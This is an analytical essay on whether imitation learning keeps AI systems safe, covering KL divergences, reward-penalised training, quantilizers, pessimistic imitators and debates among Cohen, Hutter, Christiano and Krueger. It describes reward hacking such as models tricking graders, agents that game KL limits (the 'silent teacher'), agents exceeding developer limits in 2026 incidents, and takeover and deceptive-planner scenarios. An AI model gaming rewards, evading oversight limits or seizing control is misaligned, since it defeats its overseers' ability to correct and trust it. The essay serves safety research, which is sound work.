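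Researchers disagree about whether reverse KL reduces diversity. Wang and colleagues state that it concentrates the student on the teacher's most common solution, which gives a reverse KL of −log α, where α is that solution's share of the teacher's output (0.92 nats for a share of 40%). But a student that can represent all of the teacher's solutions could copy them in the right proportions and reach a reverse KL of zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that reverse KL leads to the correct proportions in their two-mode model, where the student's class contains the correct distribution. If a student drops solutions, the cause must therefore be its limited capacity or imperfect training.

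Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe one way training fails. If the student produces a solution only 0.1% of the time, 94% of batches of 64 outputs contain no example of it, so most updates do nothing to restore it. They show that mixing in stored examples, with weights that correct for the mixing, prevents this. The problem also seems to occur in practice. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reports that outputs become less varied when a model serves as its own teacher.

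The teacher is usually at least partly an imitator too. The student's reverse KL compares it with the teacher rather than with people, so minimizing it doesn't train the student to avoid the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher answers "gravel" 5% of the time, the reverse KL is lowest when the student does too.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not need a demonstrator's probabilities. It gives each output y a reward R(y) and trains the model to earn more of it, often with a penalty for moving away from the original model Q. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the new model to Q, the ideal result is a new distribution proportional to

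Q(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Suppose acceptable outputs earn a reward of 1, undemonstrated ones earn 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of each acceptable output against each undemonstrated one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If undemonstrated outputs had a total probability of 1% before training, they have about one in 2.2 million afterward.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) includes a proof that outputs with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies, so in theory this training can remove bad outputs without reducing variety among equally good ones. In practice, rewards are rarely exactly equal. If two equally common styles earn 1.0 and 0.9, their shares become 73% and 27% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the less rewarded style's share falls to about one in 22,000. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find a similar collapse onto the higher-reward mode in TTT-Discover, a recent training method, when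 its KL penalty is too weak.

A mistake in the reward can make undemonstrated behavior common. Suppose an imitator solves a hard programming problem 0.5% of the time and writes a program that tricks the automatic grader another 0.5% of the time. The grader gives both a reward of 1 and everything else 0. At β = 0.1, nearly all outputs after training earn the reward, and about half of them are tricks, because training doesn't change the ratio of tricks to real solutions. On an easy problem, which the imitator solves 60% of the time, the same training would raise the share of tricks only from 0.5% to about 0.8%.

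*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medium and hard programming problems with a grader it could exploit. Once the model discovered the exploit, its cheating rate rose to 49.8%. A stronger KL penalty reduced the cheating, but mostly by preventing useful learning as well, so the model's accuracy stayed within three points of its level before training. The researchers report that a different penalty, which they designed, suppressed the cheating and kept the gain in accuracy.

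*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects, including the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo, omit the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the formula above no longer describes the training objective, and the model can move as far from its imitative starting point as the reward and the training procedure take it.

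A released agent's behavior is weak evidence about imitation, because post-training can change how often a behavior occurs. The AI agents that exceeded their developers' limits in the 2026 incidents had been through post-training. To learn about imitation from such an incident, an investigator would have to put the base model in the same situation and estimate how often it does the same thing. If the base model did it once in 10 million attempts and the released agent once in 100, post-training would have made the behavior 100,000 times more common. Only the base model's rate would reflect imitation, and even that might come from stories or reports in which people did something similar.

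### Choosing among outputs

In best-of-n selection, a program draws n outputs from a model and returns the one with the highest score. An output can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability in a single draw. If an event happens once in a billion outputs, choosing the best of 100 can raise its probability to at most one in 10 million. At 1.2 billion outputs a week, the weekly average would rise from 1.2 events to at most 120. The average comes close to 120 only if the score nearly always ranks the event first.

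Jessica Taylor proposed a related method, the quantilizer, as a safer alternative to an agent that always takes the action with the highest score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, repeats her example of a program that tries to win money on the stock market whether or not this causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the imitator would take each one. No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the imitator. Expected harm of any kind therefore rises by at most the same factor, even if the score ignores it.

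A program can approximate a quantilizer with q = 1% by drawing 1,000 outputs and returning one of the ten best at random. Directly training a model to behave like one is harder, and a comment on Forethought's newsletter describes this as an open problem.

A KL limit protects much less than a limit on the factor by which any probability can rise. Because KL is an average, an agent can use most of its allowance on a single event. If it raises the probability of an event from p to e, its KL from the imitator is at least

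e log(e/p) + (1 − e) log((1 − e)/(1 − p))

For an event with p = 10⁻⁹, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | KL from the imitator | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 3.6 nats | 1 in 10 million |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 4.6 nats | 1 in 10 million |
| Any agent within a KL limit | 1 nat | 6% |
| Any agent within a KL limit | 4.6 nats | 25% |
| Any agent within a KL limit | 10 nats | 52% |
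| Any agent within a KL limit | 20.7 nats | 100% |

In the worst case, the probabilities that a quantilizer and a KL limit of the same size allow for a rare event can therefore differ by a factor of more than a million. Making an event of probability 10⁻⁹ certain takes a KL divergence of −log 10⁻⁹, or 20.7 nats (about 30 bits). Spread over 1,000 tokens, that is only 0.02 nats per token, which could easily be mistaken for a small change.

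A large error in the reward makes the problem worse. Suppose the error gives the one-in-a-billion event a reward of a million, while ordinary outputs earn about 1. An agent that produces the event once in 10,000 outputs raises its average reward by about 100, yet its KL divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001 nats. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites work by Kwa and colleagues showing that KL penalties can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are not extremely rare.

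Limits on selection also weaken when a program selects repeatedly. Suppose an event consists of ten successive steps, each with a probability of one in eight, so the whole event occurs about once in a billion attempts. Choosing the best of ten options at every step, with a score that favors the event, raises the probability of each step to 74% and of the whole event to about 5%. Choosing the best of ten complete outputs would raise it only to about one in 100 million. An agent that scores several options before each action can therefore produce behavior that choosing once among complete outputs would almost never produce.

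Some selection methods are less likely to pick strange outputs. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* lists one that combines best-of-n with minimum Bayes risk, a rule that favors candidates similar to the others in the sample. This puts a single odd output at a disadvantage even if its score is high.

### An agent limited by an imitator

A common safety measure is to train an agent for reward while keeping its KL divergence from an imitator of trusted people below a limit. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this may not prevent the agent from doing things those people would never do.

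Suppose people never do a certain thing, but an imitator that otherwise matches them does it 0.5% of the time. The imitator's forward KL from people is only 0.005 nats. An agent identical to the imitator has a KL of zero from it, but an infinite KL from people. Maximum likelihood keeps the imitator's forward KL small, and the KL limit keeps the agent close to the imitator, but neither bounds the agent's KL from people.

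The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could describe the demonstrator. A program of length n bits starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler explanations start with more weight. The imitator then raises the weight of the programs that predicted the recordings well.

Suppose the recordings contain no example of some event E. Each program that describes the demonstrator has a slightly longer twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then switches to whatever earns the most reward. Recordings without E fit both programs equally well, so adding more of them does not reduce the twin's weight relative to the original's. If the switch adds 30 bits, the twin keeps at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a billion, and an agent that adopts it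 diverges from the imitator by about 21 nats. The agent's later actions add little to this divergence, because the twin predicts them correctly after the switch.

The theorem holds for any reward that a program can compute. Its bound depends on the lengths of the shortest programs that compute the reward, recognize the event and calculate one further number, plus a constant, but not on how long the agent acts. More recordings help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

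Cohen and colleagues also consider a limit on total variation, the measure of mismatch that Izzo used, but it would not necessarily be better than a KL limit. With a total variation limit of 1%, an agent could move 1% of its probability to the action with the highest reward, even if the imitator were perfect and people never took that action. A KL limit would prevent this, because an action that is impossible for the imitator stays impossible for the agent.

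### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played the teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The agent earned more reward when an automatic classifier scored the student's replies as more positive. The imitator was an unmodified copy of Mixtral. The design of the agent's network kept its total KL divergence from the imitator within a fixed limit over a 256-token conversation.

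With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent, which played the teacher, learned to send empty replies. The student usually sent empty replies too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning, because once both speakers had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability. Agents with a budget of 10 nats used nearly all of it to produce the same behavior, but with less success. In longer conversations with the same budget, at least as large a share of the teacher's replies were empty.

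GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as an automatic judge, preferred the teacher played by unmodified Mixtral to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%. The sample was small, with three agents given a budget of 20 nats and four given a budget of 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had earned much less reward than the others.

Cohen and colleagues argue that people would not behave like this. A KL divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you". They are guessing, since no one counted such cases in Mixtral's training text. Text from the web also contains unfilled templates and badly copied transcripts with blank lines after the speakers' names. The experiment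 shows clearly that an agent can turn an unlikely pattern into a habit while keeping the KL divergence small, but it shows less clearly that no human had demonstrated the pattern.

### Replies and remedies

The theorem assumes an imitator that no one can build, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They answer that an ideal reasoner's failure should worry people who are building ever more careful ones. Moreover, the ideal imitator puts probability on behavior no human has shown because it lacks data about new situations, not because its capacity is limited. A small network might be unable to represent "act normally until E, then switch", and would then give that behavior less probability than the ideal imitator does. But its limits could just as well lead it to put probability on nonhuman behavior where the ideal imitator doesn't.

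Even if a harmful policy exists within the KL limit, training may not find it. An agent that samples 10 million outputs during training has about a 1% chance of producing a one-in-a-billion event. Training can't reward an event that never occurs, but it can make the event more likely by rewarding smaller steps toward it. The silent teacher probably emerged this way, since the agent could make its replies empty one at a time and earn more reward for each.

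Another remedy is to correct the reward model, which learns to score outputs from human judgments and often scores unfamiliar ones too highly. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model that avoids this. With an ordinary reward model, the trained policy did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With the pessimistic reward model, it did better without the penalty. These comparisons measured how often a policy's answers beat others, so they don't show whether the policy would avoid a one-in-a-billion event.

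Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator itself. Their pessimistic imitator considers every explanation of the demonstrator's behavior that is plausible given the recordings, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help the rest of the time. If one of the plausible explanations is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. An agent within a given KL limit of this imitator is then also within that limit of the demonstrator.

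The agent would have to stop and ask for help, although Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that such requests become rare over time. Cohen and colleagues don't know how to build the imitator efficiently. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the networks might all miss the same possibility.

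The guarantee also requires the model class to contain the correct explanation, and a capacity-limited class doesn't. If the class contains only single Gaussians, after thousands of recorded cup placements every explanation that remains plausible is close to the same wide curve over the plate, so the lowest probability they give each placement is close to that curve too. The imitator would therefore almost never ask for help, and it would still put the cup within 7.5 centimeters of the plate's center nearly 38% of the time.

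## The claim that an imitator never does what no human would do

Some researchers consider imitators safe because they copy people, and people don't do what these researchers fear most from AI. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend this view for the worst case, arguing that a sufficiently advanced program trained only to imitate people would very likely not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. Cohen also worked on the theorem about agents that seek reward within a KL limit. The two positions are compatible because he and Hutter see the danger in agents trained to be as competent as possible, not in programs trained to be as human-like as possible.

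### No human has taken control of humanity

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator will likely imitate humans well, so it will likely neither gain total control over humanity nor accept everyone's extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept everyone's extinction if they had it. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a human. They add that training pushes an imitator toward a safe target, which is behavior that nobody can distinguish from a person's. They conclude that anyone who claims an imitator would be dangerous has to show that every step leading to that danger is plausible.

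A capacity limit can weaken the premise that an advanced imitator copies well. "Advanced" presumably excludes models as crude as the single Gaussian that puts cups on the plate. But a much better model can still occasionally depart from human behavior, and the argument has to cover those cases too.

A takeover can be "easily distinguishable" from human behavior even if the model that attempts it is not. Suppose an imitator copies people perfectly in all but one output in a million. Anyone who saw the odd output would recognize it, but a judge who compared 1,000 of the model's outputs with human ones would have a 99.9% chance of missing it. The odd outputs add only a millionth of a nat to the forward KL. The model is an excellent imitator by any ordinary test, but it occasionally does something no human would do. An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020),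 has a more careful wording, that one should expect an imitator to "mostly only act in the way the mentor would".

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion can survive this objection, because most odd outputs would not bring an imitator close to taking over the world. To do that, it would have to depart from human behavior and also succeed at something no human has managed. Cohen and Hutter rely on this second requirement in their reply to a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a model infers from its recent text that it is a character in a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over the world. They answer that a human author can describe such a takeover only in outline. Since nobody can write a plan that would work, they argue, a program that imitates the author can't either, even if someone connects its output to the internet.

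*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) supports the point about ability. It proposes using models to predict what people would write under hypothetical conditions. Plain imitation would have many of the same safety benefits, but there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the abilities of the people it copies. This limit helps the safety argument, but it is also why some researchers doubt that imitation alone will produce very capable systems, and why developers train their models further for reward. The safety argument doesn't cover that further training.

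### A guarantee for events the demonstrator would avoid

The historical argument makes a takeover seem improbable but gives no bound on its probability. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a bound for a particular kind of imitator. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge.

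The imitator is an early version of the pessimistic imitator from the work on KL limits. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and otherwise asks for help. Earlier theorems assumed that the imitator could restart from the same position after each attempt. This theorem also covers work that can't be restarted, such as a sales representative's emails with a client.

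The program gives each model a starting weight and raises the weights of those that predict the demonstrator well. To decide which models are plausible, it ranks them by weight, highest first, and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model above it. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious. If the true model of the demonstrator started with weight w, the chance that it is ever excluded is at most α/w.

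Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, the agent makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants "yes" on each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the class contains 3¹², or 531,441, possible agents, including the real one. At step 1,000 of one run, the plausible models gave one combination of choices for the second client probabilities between 11% and 44%. The true probability was 22%, and the imitator used the lowest of these, 11%.

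A client quits when the recommendations clearly come from the wrong probabilities. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda set α to 10⁻¹⁴, which keeps the chance that the true agent drops off the list below one in 180 million. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the agent for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

As long as the true demonstrator is on the list, the imitator's own probability for any action is at most the demonstrator's. If the imitator asks for help with probability θ, the demonstrator's answers add at most θ times the demonstrator's probability. The total for any action is therefore at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's probability. An imitator that asks for help 1% of the time makes no action more than 1% more likely than it would be with the demonstrator acting alone, and an action that is impossible for the demonstrator stays impossible.

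These factors multiply over many steps, and the theorem bounds the combined effect. The bound is extremely loose. With the travel agent's numbers, it falls below 1 only for events that the agent would cause with probability below 10⁻ᴺ, where N is about 27 billion billion. The theorem shows that some guarantee exists for any number of steps, but the small number of requests and the loyal clients are better evidence of how the method performs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda themselves call the worst-case dependence on w a weakness.

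Another bound limits the KL divergence from the demonstrator's behavior, averaged over the imitator's own behavior. This is reverse KL, so the bound rules out events that only an imitator would cause. The total divergence grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average divergence per step shrinks toward zero.

All of these results require the class to contain an exact model of the demonstrator. In theory this is a mild requirement, since the class could consist of every computer program. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that it is often infeasible in practice, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They suggest that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator plausibly won't cause them often either.

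But even a limited model's best approximation may put a lot of probability on bad events, as the single Gaussian does on the plate.

### The robot that can only stack slowly

In the Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses "copycat" for a program that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He grants that a system that "never does anything you wouldn't do" is attractive, since it would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would. But humans and machines have different abilities, and most real systems won't be able to match a person exactly in any rich domain. Christiano concludes that a limited copycat does not come with this guarantee, and that we shouldn't want the guarantee anyway.

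Christiano gives the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the other 5% of the time the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can't work that fast, so it can either stack the blocks in 10 seconds or fail in nearly the same way as the person. Christiano claims that under many natural definitions, the best imitation is to fail every time. These include maximizing the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, minimizing the KL divergence, and making the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

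The table applies these definitions to three robots. The third column gives the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing in a single trial. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how well an ideal classifier could tell them apart. The last column gives the robot's off-support mass.

| Robot | Reverse KL | Same as the person | Jensen-Shannon | Forward KL | Undemonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
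| Always stacks slowly | infinite | 0% | 0.69 nats | infinite | 100% |
| Stacks slowly 95%, fails 5% | infinite | 0.25% | 0.66 nats | infinite | 95% |
| Always fails | 3.0 nats | 5% | 0.59 nats | infinite | 0% |

Christiano doesn't specify the direction of the KL divergence, and his claim holds for reverse KL. The person fails 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails has a reverse KL of log 20, or 3.0 nats. Any robot that ever stacks slowly has an infinite reverse KL, because the person never does. None of the three robots ever stacks the blocks in 3 seconds, so forward KL is infinite for all of them and can't rank them.

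With a small change to the example, forward KL can rank the robots, and its ranking agrees with Christiano's. Suppose the robot can also attempt a fast stack, which works once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise collapses. A robot that always attempts the fast stack has a forward KL of 6.4 nats. One that stacks slowly 95% of the time and attempts the fast stack the rest of the time has 9.4 nats. The extra 3.0 nats are the penalty −log(1 − e) for giving probability e = 0.95 to slow stacking, which was not demonstrated. Maximum likelihood would therefore select the first robot, which drops the blocks 99.9% of the time.

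The user wants the second robot in the table, which succeeds as often as the person but takes longer. No recording shows anyone stacking blocks in 10 seconds, so 95% of its behavior is undemonstrated. The robot that always fails does only things the person also does, so it fully satisfies the imitator's guarantee, but it is useless. In a task like surgery, such a robot could be dangerous, because a surgeon's rare mistakes are also demonstrated behavior. A guarantee that a model stays within the demonstrator's support doesn't limit how often it repeats the demonstrator's worst behavior.

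The outcome also depends on how someone describes the behavior. If the recordings noted only whether the blocks ended up stacked, the slow robot that fails 5% of the time would match the person exactly, with a KL of zero in both directions. That description assumes speed doesn't matter, which the recordings alone can't justify. The assumption is reasonable for stacking blocks, but not for a driver braking in front of a pedestrian, where braking three times as slowly is a different outcome. Speed is also easy to leave out of a description, whereas listing which differences between two written answers matter is much harder.

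Christiano suggests falling back on maximization, for example by having a rater score how well each action carries out the intended behavior. That would favor the slow robot, but he acknowledges that it also brings in the problems of training for reward.

He later wrote that his main motivation for the essay was the case of imitating an amplified human. There, a person works with AI assistants, a new model learns to imitate the whole team, and copies of that model become the assistants in the next round. Each round is meant to produce a more capable demonstrator, so a model of fixed size will eventually be unable to match it. This makes the essay less of a reason to worry about imitating unaided people, although the robot example involves an ordinary person and a machine with a different body.

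### Copying a person who plans

David Krueger, an AI researcher, raises a different problem in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People make decisions partly by planning, so a flexible model that learns to copy their decisions should learn something close to their planning process. It probably won't learn that process exactly, and Krueger worries that the result could be a planner with aims that people don't share, which might seek power to achieve them. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns the same planning without the limit.

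Krueger presents this as an uncertain worry and lists replies to it. The model may lack the context behind a person's decisions and so learn something different. Small errors in the copy may be harmless. Designers could also restrict the model class so that it can't represent planning, but this deliberate limit on capacity would have the same side effects as any other. In the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, he adds that the problem isn't specific to human demonstrators. Supervised learning seems safe because it has no built-in incentive to influence the world, but that may give people false confidence about what a trained model will do.

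Cohen and Hutter restate the worry in a stronger form. "Achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might adopt the first and then pursue X by taking control of everything. They answer that no human has ever pursued a goal that way. Even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper doesn't seize the world's resources to make sure the paper is good. A model that predicted such behavior would predict ordinary behavior very badly, so training would select against it.

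They also consider a learner that predicts people correctly in most situations but assumes they plan perfectly in a few. They call this a "curiously cumbersome" explanation of the data and write that if a small change to the model would predict people better, an advanced algorithm will likely make it.

This last reply is weaker for a limited model, because correcting one error can use capacity that would reduce the loss more elsewhere. Suppose an office worker drops any task that would take longer than a week, which happens with one task in 1,000. A model that plans without a time limit copies the worker exactly on the other 999 and gives the worker's choice a probability of 1 in 1,000 on the long one. The average loss is about 0.007 nats per task. If learning the limit would use capacity that reduces the loss on the other tasks by 0.01 nats, a model trained by maximum likelihood won't learn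 it. The model then keeps working on nearly every task the worker would have dropped.

The example supports Krueger's mechanism, but only in a mild form. The planner's difference from the worker adds little to the loss because it appears only in rare situations. A planner that tried to take control whenever it had a goal would differ from people in almost every task, and its loss would be very large. In a later online discussion, Krueger called a version of this reply a very good argument, but he remained concerned that networks partway through training might learn to plan in general before they learn the limits people place on planning.

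Cohen and Hutter also reply to a scenario from Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), whose examples, they note, concern reinforcement learning. In this scenario, a planner inside an imitator could copy people during training so that updates leave its own goal intact, and then pursue that goal after release. They answer that some part of the network must calculate what a human would do. During training, the planner's only useful task would be to approve that part's output, and a constant "yes" would do this equally well. Training would therefore gradually reuse the planner's parameters for better imitation.

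A capacity limit strengthens this reply, since a small network has fewer parameters to spare for a planner that doesn't lower the loss. But Cohen and Hutter say the argument depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive. Parameters used for both planning and imitation could complicate it, although Cohen and Hutter expect training to erode the planner even then.

### Size, content and the people being copied

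Some of these disagreements are about the size of the off-support mass, and experiments could help settle them. Cohen and Hutter's premise that advanced imitators copy well is a claim about this size, and so is the hope of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda that their guarantee roughly holds when the class only approximates the demonstrator. If tests showed that a model's total off-support mass was one in a trillion outputs, then even at 1.2 billion outputs a week it would do something undemonstrated only about once in 16 years, and it would hardly matter what that behavior was.

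If an imitator put a one-in-a-million probability on behavior no human has shown, the kind of behavior would matter a great deal, but log loss penalizes garbled sentences and the pursuit of an inhuman aim equally. Krueger's disagreement with Cohen and Hutter is therefore mainly about the kind of behavior, because even very unlikely behavior could include that of a competent planner. Christiano's example is entirely about that question. The robot that puts no probability on behavior no human has shown always drops the blocks, and measuring that probability more accurately would not show which robot to use.

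Another objection concerns the people being copied. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter named Matthew argued that lack of ability, rather than lack of willingness, explains why nobody has taken control of humanity. History therefore contains no evidence about what a person would do with that much power. He guessed that at least 10% of people would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent if they could. Another commenter replied that most people want little more once they are comfortable, and that a good imitator would share this trait.

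Matthew agrees that imitators are probably safe, but only because he expects them to be weak, and he considers weakness an unreliable basis for safety in the long run. Cohen and Hutter partly answer this by claiming that very few people would accept extinction. But that claim about motives doesn't cover a person who would rule over everyone else and keep them alive. Reducing the probability that an imitator puts on things no human would do wouldn't help with this problem, because a perfect copy of such a person, given the same power, would do the same.
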